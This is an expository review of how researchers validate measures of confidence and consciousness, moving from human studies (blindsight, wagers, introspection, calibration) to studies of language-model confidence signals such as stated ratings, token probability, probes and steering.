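It makes sense to check what a woman tells her partner against her private bet only if we trust the bet more. Researchers who study consciousness face similar choices because their measures often conflict. *Measuring consciousness: relating behavioural and neurophysiological approaches* (Seth, Dienes and colleagues, 2008) presents these conflicts in a table covering seven kinds of measure: accuracy, deliberate control over the use of knowledge, subjective reports (including confidence ratings), wagers, and three kinds of brain activity. Each cell concerns information that counts as conscious by one measure and unconscious by another, and shows whether researchers have observed that conflict, consider it possible or rule it out.

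### Two conflicts and the theories behind them

Some people answer accurately but say they know nothing, as in blindsight. Relying entirely on accuracy means assuming that information is conscious whenever a person can use it to choose correctly, while relying entirely on reports means assuming a higher-order theory, which holds that a mental state is conscious only if the person is aware of being in it. A man with blindsight consciously sees the light under the first assumption but not under the second. Testing him again won't settle which is right, because both sides already agree that he answers correctly and says he sees nothing.

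People who learned hidden rules for letter strings could control which set of rules they applied, even when they said they were guessing. Integration theories hold that conscious information is available to many mental processes, so this control suggests that people knew the rules consciously. A higher-order theory implies that they didn't, because they were unaware of knowing anything. Control and self-report can also conflict in the opposite direction. When people have to name the ink color of the word "red" printed in green, they can report what the word means but can't stop its meaning from interfering. So neither measure is simply a stricter version of the other.

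Seth and colleagues link confidence ratings and wagers to higher-order theories too. Michel, in *Confidence in consciousness research*, objects that David Rosenthal, a leading higher-order theorist, rejects confidence ratings as a measure of consciousness. Michel needs only the weaker assumption that people's confidence depends on conscious information and not on unconscious information, but this is still a theory about how the mind works. Measures of confidence also depend on theories. To infer confidence from a bet, we need a theory of how people weigh gains and losses, and to infer it from a response time, a theory of how they gather evidence.

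### Seven reasons for trusting a measure

Researchers usually defend a measure by claiming one or more of the following:

1. It tracks accuracy best.
2. It misses little and includes little that is irrelevant.
3. It resists known biases.
4. It gives people a reason to reveal what they believe.
5. It asks directly about the target.
6. It gives the same result on repetition.
7. It agrees with other measures in ways that a theory predicts.

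If a measure tracks accuracy well, that is a good reason to choose it for detecting errors. In rats, waiting time predicted whether a choice was correct much better than reaction time did, which is a reason to prefer it. Tracking accuracy is a weaker reason if we want to know how sure someone was when she chose, since a later rating may track accuracy better only because more evidence has arrived.

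Psychologists would like a measure to be both exhaustive and exclusive, but they can rarely tell whether it is, so this criterion hasn't settled whether visibility ratings are better than confidence ratings. Like Dienes and Seth, Michel argues that visibility ratings include too much, such as glimpses of features that don't matter for the task. Michel also describes an experiment by Vlassova and colleagues in which people judged the direction of moving dots. Beforehand, they were shown other moving dots in one eye, which a stronger image in the other eye hid from awareness. When the hidden dots moved in the same direction as the visible ones, people became more accurate, but their confidence and meta-d′ didn't change.

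This suggests that confidence ratings can exclude unconscious information. But people in the digit experiment could judge their accuracy better than chance even for digits they said they hadn't seen. Michel replies that they may have partly seen some of those digits. Timmermans and Cleeremans, in *How can we measure awareness?*, doubt that any measure is perfectly exhaustive and exclusive, because any task may draw on both conscious and unconscious information.

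Resistance to a known bias is a good reason to prefer one of two similar measures. Dienes and Seth's card bets are better than ordinary bets because loss aversion can't affect them. But no behavioral measure is free of every bias. Seth and colleagues point out that all of them require people to decide when to respond, and many things can affect that decision. Even d′, which researchers often treat as free of bias, can depend on the procedure. Timmermans and Cleeremans cite an experiment in which d′ for a masked stimulus fell when people had to divide their attention between that stimulus and the one that followed.

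Incentives to reveal beliefs have helped less than one might expect. When researchers paid people for predicting their own memory, the predictions became overconfident. Incentives probably matter more when people have a motive to hide what they think. In the experiments with simulated partners, people's requests for another look suggested that they had adjusted their public ratings to suit the partner.

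Asking people directly is a sensible default for learning what they believe or experience. Seth and colleagues point out that a bet expresses the same judgment as a confidence rating, but less directly, which counts against the claim that wagers are a direct measure of awareness. Timmermans and Cleeremans consider verbal reports the most direct method we have, although people may leave out vague experiences or details they wrongly think are irrelevant.

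People can also answer a direct question wrongly without realizing it. In a 1977 study by Nisbett and Wilson, people judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. Most chose the last pair they had examined and said they chose it for its quality. But Timmermans and Cleeremans note that someone can be wrong about why she chose something without being wrong about what she experienced.

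A measure that gives different results each time is a poor basis for comparing people, but a consistent one may still be wrong. Average confidence is much more stable from day to day than M-ratio, yet it mostly reflects how people habitually use the scale. Repeating the measurements therefore doesn't show which is the better measure of insight. Mckilliam explains in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* that averaging over many trials removes random errors, such as pressing the wrong key. But if one person says "no experience" where another would say "brief glimpse", more trials won't remove the difference.

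The best of the seven reasons for trusting a measure is that it agrees with another measure as a theory predicts, provided that rival theories predict something else. Agreement alone is a much weaker reason. Michel's *The Mismeasure of Consciousness* gives the example of the Perceptual Awareness Scale, on which people give higher ratings when they are more accurate. This doesn't show that the scale measures how conscious they are, because a sharper image could raise both ratings and accuracy. Steinhauser and Yeung's experiment with payoffs for reporting errors was a better test, because the two explanations of the later brain signal predicted different results. The outcome favored the explanation that the signal reflects evidence of an error rather than the decision to report one.

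### Why validation seems circular

To know whether mercury rises evenly with temperature, we seem to need another way of measuring temperature. If we use a second thermometer, we have to validate that one too. Michel calls this the problem of coordination: good measures and good theories require each other. Michel also distinguishes a valid measure, which measures the intended quantity, from an accurate one, which gives results close to the true values.

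Michel's *Calibration in Consciousness Science* describes the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine's argument that the problem is especially bad for consciousness. On her account, researchers treat introspection as the only valid way to detect conscious experience, so they have nothing to check it against. Alvin Goldman makes a similar point about brain signals that correlate with reports. The correlation can't validate the reports unless we already know that the signal accurately measures consciousness.

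Confidence is slightly easier to study because researchers can at least check whether people's answers are correct. However, they can't tell from accuracy alone whether someone's confidence rating reflects what that person believes. A bet could help, but we would need to know that it reflects the person's belief.

### Checking introspection against abilities

*Calibrating Introspection* (Spener, 2015) proposes that we trust introspective judgments when they help explain what people can do. For example, a birdwatcher focuses her binoculars by judging whether things look sharp or fuzzy. If she couldn't judge this correctly, it would be hard to explain how she gets them into focus. She also gets feedback every time she tries.

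Researchers could compare many such abilities to find out when introspection works well and how much detail to trust. It probably works better when people are alert and not distracted. People are fairly good at ordering the right amount of food, so they can presumably tell whether they are very hungry or only slightly hungry. But they often leave a bite on the plate or want a little more, so there is less reason to trust them about exactly how hungry they are.

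We could test confidence similarly, by seeing whether people know when to check their answers. If a woman mostly rechecks answers that are wrong, we have some reason to trust her when she says she is unsure, but this would not show that she can tell 71% confidence from 73%. Spener also accepts that an ability can have another explanation. Someone may order the right pizza because a medium has always been enough before, just as a monkey may have learned when opting out brings more reward.

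### What thermometers suggest

Michel uses Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer to argue that an imperfect measure can help validate a better one. Scientists checked the first instruments against their own sensations of hot and cold. They knew these sensations could be wrong, but had no reason to think they usually were. The instruments agreed with sensation in ordinary cases and did better in some unusual ones. For example, if you put one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water will feel cold to one hand and warm to the other, so at least one sensation must be wrong.

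Michel starts with two rough principles about consciousness. The better people see something, the more likely they are to be conscious of it, and they can usually tell whether they are. A measure that follows accuracy in ordinary cases but people's reports in blindsight, where accuracy seems misleading, would be better than accuracy alone. Seth and colleagues also draw on Chang, and expect measures and theories to correct each other over time.

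Mckilliam objects that the reports of people with blindsight don't conflict with each other the way the sensations from the two hands do. These people consistently deny seeing anything, and only their accuracy suggests otherwise. If two equally reliable friends disagree about whether it is raining, we should suspend judgment, and choosing between the denials and the accuracy may be as arbitrary as choosing between the friends. The comparison with water is also hard to apply to confidence, because researchers don't know in advance whether a person's rating and bet reflect the same state.

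Mckilliam proposes looking for the best explanation of all the evidence, and gives the example of people who say they have no mental images. After imagining one of two patterns, most people are more likely to see that pattern first when researchers show a different one to each eye. People who report no imagery show almost none of this effect. Their pupils don't respond to imagined brightness either, and their skin conductance rises less when they read frightening stories.

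If a man claims to have vivid images but shows none of these effects, and nobody can find a fault in the tests, he is probably wrong about his imagery. A woman who denies having images but shows all three effects is a harder case, because she might have unconscious images. Mckilliam suggests looking for other signs that some people have only unconscious imagery. The evidence so far is mixed, since one group with low imagery scores still took longer to mentally rotate shapes through larger angles.

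Researchers can also model the measure itself. They predict its results with and without a suspected source of error, then see which prediction fits. Michel gives the example of cesium clocks, which physicists corrected by modeling the effects of atomic collisions and magnetic fields. Fleming and Dolan similarly modeled the effect of loss aversion on bets, though their model didn't predict all of their results.

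Irvine doubts that this will be easy for introspection, because so many factors could affect people's reports. Eric Schwitzgebel calls introspection "a cognitive confluence of crazy spaghetti". The objection is weaker for confidence, because researchers already have detailed models of how it is measured. But several of those models fit the same results, so having a model is not enough to show that a measure is valid.

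### Choosing a measure for a purpose

These solutions assume that the measures share a target. Irvine (2011), in *Consciousness science*, argues that "consciousness" isn't a viable scientific concept and that researchers misuse dissociations to identify measures of it. If there is no single thing to measure, asking which measure is right is a mistake. This seems too pessimistic as a general conclusion about confidence, because ratings, bets and waiting times all track accuracy to some extent. But it is a reasonable warning against assuming that they measure exactly the same thing.

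Much of the disagreement disappears once researchers say what they want a measure for. To predict errors, they should use whichever signal best separates right answers from wrong ones, even if the person is unaware of it. To describe how long a line looked, they should ask people to reproduce it. To explain behavior, they need to measure the information that guided it, which may differ from one action to another. For example, the typists' reports would be a poor guide to when their fingers slowed down, but a better one to which errors they would apologize for.

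The purpose also determines how accurate a measure has to be. Michel considers a measure accurate enough if a more accurate one would have led to the same conclusion. Galileo's telescope was crude, but it was good enough to show that the moon has craters. Similarly, asking people to say "guess" or "sure" may be enough to decide which answers to check again, but not to set betting odds.

Sometimes neither measure is wrong, and the best response to a conflict is to divide the concept being measured. Seth and colleagues distinguish knowing that a judgment is right from knowing why it is right. A native speaker can be certain that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say why. Her high confidence rating shows that she is aware of knowing that the sentence is ungrammatical, and her failure to state the rule suggests that she isn't aware of knowing the reason. We can accept both results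 instead of choosing one to settle whether her knowledge of grammar is "really" conscious.

Disagreement between measures can also change what an experiment seems to show. Some researchers link consciousness to a brain signal about 200 milliseconds after a stimulus appears, partly because it varies with ratings on the Perceptual Awareness Scale. Others favor a signal at about 300 milliseconds. Michel argues that the scale may measure how clear an image is, which could differ from how conscious the person is of it. If so, the earlier signal might reflect clarity while the later one reflects consciousness.

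If every conflict between measures justified a new concept, no measure could be wrong. Loss aversion can explain low bets without a second kind of confidence. People's requests for another look provide better support for distinguishing private from public confidence. Before splitting a concept, researchers should rule out known biases and differences in timing. They should then check that each part predicts something the other doesn't.

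## Do a language model's confidence signals come apart in the same ways?

If verbalized confidence and token probability measure different things, each should predict something the other doesn't. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this with a design borrowed from studies of animals that make a choice and then decide whether to wait for a reward. A language model answers a question, rates its confidence, and then decides whether to stand by the answer.

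### Answering first and committing later

In the first stage, the model answers and then, in reply to a separate prompt, rates its confidence with one of ten labels or a number from 0 to 100. The prompts at this stage don't mention abstaining. In the second stage, the model sees its answer again and either sends it to a fictitious user or abstains, in which case the user receives "I don't know". Because the model has already answered, Kumaran can check whether the answers it withheld were correct, which isn't possible when a monkey opts out.

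Kumaran first tested four models that answered without writing out their reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. The models answered four-option factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark and ten-option science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. Kumaran calculated token probability from the probabilities each model assigned to the option letters.

Token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than the label ratings did, with areas under the type-2 curve of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.53 to 0.65. Kumaran then calculated a similar area for the second stage. This is the chance that an answer the model committed to had higher confidence than one it withheld. The decision-truth gap is the difference between the two:

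decision-truth gap = area for the decision − area for correctness

| Signal | Median gap without reasoning | Median gap with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Label ratings | +0.13 | +0.16 |
| Ratings from 0 to 100 | +0.20 | – |
| Token probability | +0.02 | −0.03 |

The model's confidence ratings predicted whether it would answer or abstain better than they predicted whether its answer was right. Token probability predicted both about equally well. The pattern still held when Kumaran removed a warning about wrong answers from the abstention prompt.

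The last column comes from Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B, which all reasoned before answering. Kumaran also tested them on two harder benchmarks. The gap for ratings was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Token probability is harder to interpret in these models because, after reasoning to an answer, a model usually assigns that answer's letter a probability near 1. Ratings separated right from wrong answers better than token probability did in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare them.

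### Two explanations of the gap

Kumaran considers two accounts. In the first, a confidence rating is a noisy estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, and the model abstains when the rating falls below a threshold. In the second, the rating also reflects a readiness to commit to an answer that is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

The first account can produce a gap too. Suppose a model's ratings are perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 50% to 100%, and the model abstains whenever its rating is below 70%. The ratings predict abstention perfectly, so the area for abstention is 1. But some answers rated 90% are wrong and some rated 55% are right, so the area for correctness is only 0.72. The gap is 0.28, even though the ratings reflect only an estimate of accuracy.

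To test the accounts, Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that token probability could predict. For label ratings, the remainder still predicted abstention (median area 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). When Kumaran instead removed the part of token probability that the ratings could predict, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). Kumaran concludes that the ratings reflect a separate readiness to commit.

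This test is less decisive than it seems. Kumaran reasons that under the first account the remainder should be measurement noise and so predict nothing. But if the model abstains because its rating is low, any noise in the rating will also affect whether it abstains. The remainder would then predict abstention but not correctness, as Kumaran found.

In some combinations, the remainder was slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. A systematic mistake could cause this, though random noise wouldn't. For example, if a model overestimates its accuracy on geography questions, it will rate its geography answers highly and commit to them, including the wrong ones. Its ratings would then reflect a poor estimate of its accuracy, not a separate readiness to commit. Either way, the results show that something besides the evidence in token probability affects both ratings and decisions.

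### Changing the decision from inside

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's activations just after it had answered, before it saw the abstention prompt. The probe for whether the model would later abstain had an area of 0.94, while the probe for whether its answer was correct had an area of only 0.66. Before the model answered, at the end of the question, the areas were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of this information appeared only after it answered. The abstention probe's outputs formed two clusters, and the smaller one contained 15.7% of trials, almost the same as the 15.3% on which the model abstained.

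These are correlations, so Kumaran tried to change the decision by steering, or adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations while it runs. The pattern was the difference between the average activations for the 100 highest and 100 lowest ratings, minus the part it shared with a similar pattern for token probability. Steering towards low confidence in the second stage made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model seldom abstained anyway. Steering with the pattern specific to token probability also changed how often the model abstained.

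This is good evidence that whatever is specific to ratings can influence decisions, though it comes from one model and 200 test questions. In Gemma 3, the two patterns were too similar to separate. Steering also can't distinguish a readiness to commit from a mistaken estimate of accuracy, because changing either should affect the decision.

Kumaran compares token probability to the evidence in a first-order model and stated confidence to a second-order judgment. Stated confidence does resemble a second-order judgment in that it comes after the answer and draws on other information. But in people, extra information often makes confidence a better guide to accuracy, whereas in the four models without reasoning, stated confidence was a worse guide than token probability.

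### Ratings that contradict bets

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports a more direct conflict in five Qwen2.5 models. These models are small and fairly old, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model answered 3,000 questions about facts and mathematics. The researchers measured confidence in three ways: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. For that choice, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass earned nothing.

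If the numbers, labels and choices all reflected one estimate, they should rank the questions in much the same order. The researchers had set 0.60 as the lowest acceptable correlation. Numbers and labels correlated at 0.13, numbers and choices at −0.07, and labels and choices at 0.25.

When the numerical rating was 90 or higher, the models still passed 26.8% of the time. At 90% confidence, the expected score for answering is:

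0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = +0.7

Passing scores 0, so a model maximizes its expected score by answering whenever its confidence is above 67%. Loss aversion could explain a pass at 90% confidence only if each lost point counted more than 4.5 times as much as each point won. That would make the model about as loss-averse as the most loss-averse person in Fleming and Dolan's experiment.

Inflated ratings are a more likely explanation. The models gave a rating of at least 90 for 13,121 of 15,000 questions. Yet on a set of 842 test questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had every signal, only 28% of answers were correct. At that accuracy, answering loses about 1.2 points on average, so passing was usually wise. The clustering of ratings near 100 also helps explain the low correlations, because ratings that hardly vary are a poor way to rank questions.

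The researchers compared calibration on the same 842 questions. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0 is perfect. They also calculated resolution, which is how much accuracy differs between confidence levels.

| Signal | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label ratings | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
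| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Label ratings have the best calibration and the worst resolution. With 28% of answers correct, the highest possible resolution is about 0.20. The ratings achieve 16% of that, and sampling agreement achieves 31%. The researchers converted the raw ratings into calibrated probabilities, and the table uses the converted ones. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, no converted rating was above 50%. The ratings therefore resemble those of the man who gets 60% of a quiz right and rates every answer 60%. Sampling agreement has the best Brier score, but it requires ten answers to every question.

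### Does a free-form answer have a d′?

These areas can't separate good metacognition from an easy task, which is why psychologists use M-ratio. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied it to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium. In separate tasks, the models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each task has two possible answers, so d′ has its normal meaning. The models completed at least 10,000 trials per task.

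M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the confidence ratings never reflected all of the evidence behind the answers. As expected, the area under the type-2 curve depended heavily on d′, with a correlation of 0.9 across models and tasks. In one comparison, ranking by area and ranking by M-ratio put different models first.

In separate trials, Servajean and Servajean described one answer as risky, and the models generally gave it less readily, much as people do when one kind of error has worse consequences. There were no confidence ratings on these trials, so we don't know whether confidence would have changed too.

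The method is hard to apply to open questions. Someone judging whether lines are long or short has a false-alarm rate for "long", but there is no equivalent when she names the capital of Australia. Treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two kinds of stimulus doesn't help, as Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*. If a model has high confidence in 70% of its correct answers and 40% of its errors, those two rates give a "d′" of 0.78. The same rates also determine meta-d′, so M-ratio will be close to 1 however good or bad the model's confidence is.

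This objection seems to apply to Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*. They report M-ratios of 0.62 to 0.92 for six models on a 0–100 confidence scale, and higher ones on a 0–20 scale. However, they calculate d′ from the shares of correct and incorrect answers that receive high confidence, so both the numerator and denominator of the ratio come from the ratings.

Cacioli uses Dayan's information measure instead, with token probability as the confidence signal. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, token probability removed 15% to 30% of the uncertainty about whether a trivia answer was right. An earlier version of the paper ranked Mistral first on this measure, but the automatic marking had missed many correct answers inside longer sentences. Correcting the marking moved Mistral down to third and raised its accuracy by 13 percentage points. An error in marking can therefore easily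 look like a difference in metacognition.

Using token probability this way also means that one quantity is both the evidence for an answer and the confidence in it. On a multiple-choice question, a language model normally chooses the option with the highest probability, and the researcher then reads that probability as the language model's confidence. This is the first-order model of human confidence almost by definition, so token probability can't reveal that a language model has detected an error in the answer it is giving, though a separate rating can.

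With free-form answers, token probability also depends on how predictable the wording is. Cacioli calls token probability a measure of fluency, which makes it similar to the feeling of ease that people sometimes mistake for accuracy.

### Do the activations contain more than the rating?

Probes often separate right from wrong answers better than stated confidence does. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared the two in five models with up to 32 billion parameters. After the models had answered, the best probe had a larger area under the curve than stated confidence, by 0.10 for factual questions, 0.07 for mathematics and 0.15 for logic.

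The difference was larger in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), a study of Gemma 3 4B. On trivia questions, stated confidence had an area of 0.55, barely better than chance. A measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens reached 0.70, and the main probe reached 0.81. Cacioli also reports an area of 0.999 for a score based on ten repeated answers. That score is the number of correct answers, so it requires the answer key and isn't sampling agreement in the usual sense.

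Probes don't always distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares the two in an 8-billion-parameter model trained to make forecasts. Both had an area under the curve of 0.76, but the probe was better calibrated, with an error of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. Forecasts that the model stated with 93% confidence came true 70% of the time.

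The probe's advantage in calibration is not very surprising, because researchers train the probe on answers they have already marked, while the model gives its ratings without those marks. A fairer test would use the same marked answers to recalibrate the ratings. But recalibration can't improve how the ratings rank answers, so the larger areas that Kale and Cacioli found are stronger evidence that ratings leave out information in the activations.

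A probe may also detect features of the question rather than the model's assessment of its answer. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers would disagree. For factual questions, a classifier that used only the words in the question did at least as well in 9 of 11 cases as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe worked. Obscure names, for example, might be enough to predict inconsistent answers.

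Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models represent accuracy and stated confidence separately. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space, and the two directions were almost perpendicular. The main figures come from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has not been trained to follow instructions. The researchers could also steer stated confidence, moving Llama-3.1-8B's average on mathematics questions from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%.

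The perpendicular directions are weaker evidence of separate systems than they seem, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If stated confidence hardly tracks accuracy, we should also expect the two probes to use different features, whether or not the model has a separate system for each.

Miao and Ungar also compared the average difference between high and low confidence with the average difference between high and low accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, the two were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. The signals seem to conflict more when the model does both tasks at once.

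Training can partly fix the ratings. Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B to state high confidence on questions it usually got right. The planned version failed because nearly all of its training examples had high confidence. After Cacioli added questions the model usually got wrong, the area for stated confidence rose from 0.55 to 0.77. But its stated confidence was then 5% or 95% almost every time, and its accuracy on trivia fell by 7.5 percentage points.

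### The same answer scored in different ways

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) show that token probability can look better or worse than stated confidence depending on where researchers measure it. They collected answers and confidence ratings from five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They then kept the answers the same and recalculated their token probabilities after different prompts.

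The area for token probability averaged 0.57 when the probability was measured after the bare question, well below the 0.70 for stated confidence. The area averaged 0.76 when the probability was measured after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The average probability also rose, from 15% to 73%. Changing the prompt reliably changed which signal was better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Most of the effect came from the instruction in the prompt, and the effect also appeared in models with up to 72 billion parameters.

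The original prompt seems the more natural choice, because it is the prompt the model actually answered. After the bare question, a low probability may just mean that the model would have phrased its answer differently. Published comparisons don't all use the original prompt, so some of their disagreements may come from this difference in method.

When Kim and Kang gave models answers to rate, the models stated nearly the same confidence in plausible wrong answers as in correct ones. The models may have been rating how easy the question looked more than how good the answer was.

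The comparison also depends on how hard the questions are. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, studied models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On the hard questions in MMLU-Pro, stated confidence in the five main models was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token probability. On easier tasks, neither signal was consistently better calibrated. Some researchers define token probability as the raw probability of the chosen letter, while others divide that by the total for all valid letters. Switching between the two definitions changed the calibration error by 0.15 on average.

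### Reasoning length as a counterpart of response time

A model that reasons for longer before answering might be less likely to be right, like a person who responds slowly. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models trained to state their confidence. When these models stated the lowest confidence, their answers were nearly five times as long as those of versions without that training, and they often checked their own work.

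Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested length as a confidence signal in eight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Length worked very well on one benchmark, with an area of 0.965, but not consistently. Devic and colleagues had earlier found areas of 0.62 to 0.79 in reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 in base models, and attributed the difference to reasoning training. Althoubi tested this explanation using two of the models, both versions of Qwen3, that can answer with reasoning switched on or off. On open mathematics problems, length was no better a signal with reasoning on. The strongest result came from a model with no reasoning training. Althoubi thinks answer format, such as multiple choice, explains the difference between the studies.

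As with response times, length might predict accuracy only because a benchmark mixes easy questions with hard ones that require longer answers. Comparing several answers to the same question would better test whether length predicts accuracy for any other reason.

The length of a language model's reasoning also depends on settings that have little to do with doubt, just as a person's response time depends partly on how cautious they are. For example, a developer can make a model reason past the point where it would normally stop. A higher bound makes decisions more accurate in the drift-diffusion model, but Althoubi cites a study in which this extra reasoning made answers less accurate and more varied.

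Length doesn't seem to explain all the disagreements between other signals either. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares the confidence expressed in a model's reasoning with three estimates of its internal confidence. In two open models, how well they matched depended more on which estimate was used than on how long the reasoning was.

Reasoning changes the other signals too. Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would be identical. For the smaller Qwen3 model, this was 38% on a set of mathematics problems with reasoning off and 51% with it on. The chance rose with reasoning on in all ten comparisons across two model sizes and five benchmarks. Agreement among sampled answers is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right when reasoning is on. In the smaller model, high token probabilities went with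 correct answers when reasoning was off but with errors when it was on.

### Results from newer models

Much of the evidence about activations and token probability comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. Outsiders usually can't examine the activations of the leading commercial models, so studies of these models mostly use stated confidence.

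Kale tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two commercial models from early 2026, by asking for their confidence before and after they answered. On mathematics, the average area, a measure of how well confidence tracks accuracy, rose from 0.61 before answering to 0.77 afterwards. People's ratings also tend to track accuracy better after a choice. But people who rate their confidence before choosing have usually seen the evidence, whereas these models had not yet worked on the problem.

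Commercial models also use some confidence ratings far more than others. Dai and Wang found that Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95, and it was right on 85% of the questions where it gave that rating. These ratings overstate accuracy by much less than the small models' ratings did on MMLU-Pro, though the questions were also different.

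There is some evidence that reasoning improves calibration. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Yoon and colleagues that the stated confidence of reasoning models is well calibrated. But Althoubi cites a study from the same year in which reasoning models became more overconfident as they reasoned more deeply. Good calibration would also be compatible with Kumaran's results, because calibrated ratings can still be better at predicting whether a model will commit to an answer than whether the answer is right.

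## Which human criteria can be applied to language models?

The seven reasons for trusting a measure of human confidence assume that people have some confidence to measure. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask whether language models have any. They call a degree of confidence in a proposition a "credence". In people, a credence is a mental state that helps explain their behavior. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences too, but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also argue that even if models have credences, stated confidence, sampling agreement and token probability might all be unreliable measures of them.

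### Three ways to miss a credence

A language model writes by drawing one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, from a list of possible tokens with different probabilities. If it might say 70%, 80% or 95%, chance partly decides which number appears, so a single report is unreliable. Researchers can ask many times and look at the spread of answers, but the spread depends on settings that the user chooses. The main one is temperature, *T*, which controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. If *x*ₖ is the model's raw score for token *k*, the probability of drawing it is:

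*p*ₖ = exp(*x*ₖ/*T*) / Σ exp(*x*ᵢ/*T*)

Suppose a model can give only two answers and says "Fincher" 75% of the time at a temperature of 1. The same model will say "Fincher" 90% of the time at 0.5 and 63% of the time at 2. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from the full list of tokens. But they see no explanation of why the resulting frequencies should match credences.

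The problem with token probability is that it belongs to tokens, while a credence belongs to a proposition. Suppose we ask a model whether Fincher directed the film, and its next token is "Yes" with a probability of 50%, "Absolutely" with 10%, "No" with 15%, "Probably" with 20% and something irrelevant with 5%. Keeling and Street consider three rules for turning such numbers into a credence:

| Rule | Credence | Problem |
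|---|---|---|
| Use the probability of "Yes" | 50% | Ignores other ways of saying yes |
| Add up all the ways of saying yes | 60% | Treats irrelevant tokens as if they counted against the answer |
| Divide that sum by the total for yes and no | 80% | Ignores "Probably" |

There is no obvious way to combine a 20% chance of saying "probably" with a 60% chance of saying yes. The probabilities also change when researchers reword the question.

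The best reply is that much of this is also true of people. Their confidence ratings vary from trial to trial and with the wording of the question, yet we don't conclude that the ratings are uninformative. A measure of credence only has to rise and fall with the credence, for reasons we understand. Restricting the model to two possible answers removes most synonyms, and averaging over several wordings reduces the effect of any one of them.

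Keeling and Street think the most promising argument that language models have credences would be that credences best explain what models can do. Declining to answer may be one such ability. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o's token probability predicted which questions it would decline much better than the questions' difficulty or content did. Gemma 3 27B declined 66.5% of the time when steered towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. However, the researchers built the steering pattern by comparing trials where the model strongly preferred an answer to declining with trials where it only slightly preferred one, so the pattern may partly represent a preference for answering. The result makes it reasonable to test measures of model confidence, but not to assume that they reflect a credence.

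### Tracking accuracy

Researchers can test how well a measure tracks accuracy in models the same way they do in people, by checking the answers. No single measure does best in every experiment. Token probability often beat stated confidence in the experiments described earlier, but stated confidence did very well in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026). On 100 trivia questions, the area under the type-2 curve for stated confidence was 0.96 for one model and 0.94 for another, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement with three further answers. These figures are imprecise because the models made only nine and eight errors, respectively.

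*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a much worse result for six leading models asked to identify an author's age. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.12 with its accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. Stated confidence was a better predictor of which model had answered than of whether the answer was correct.

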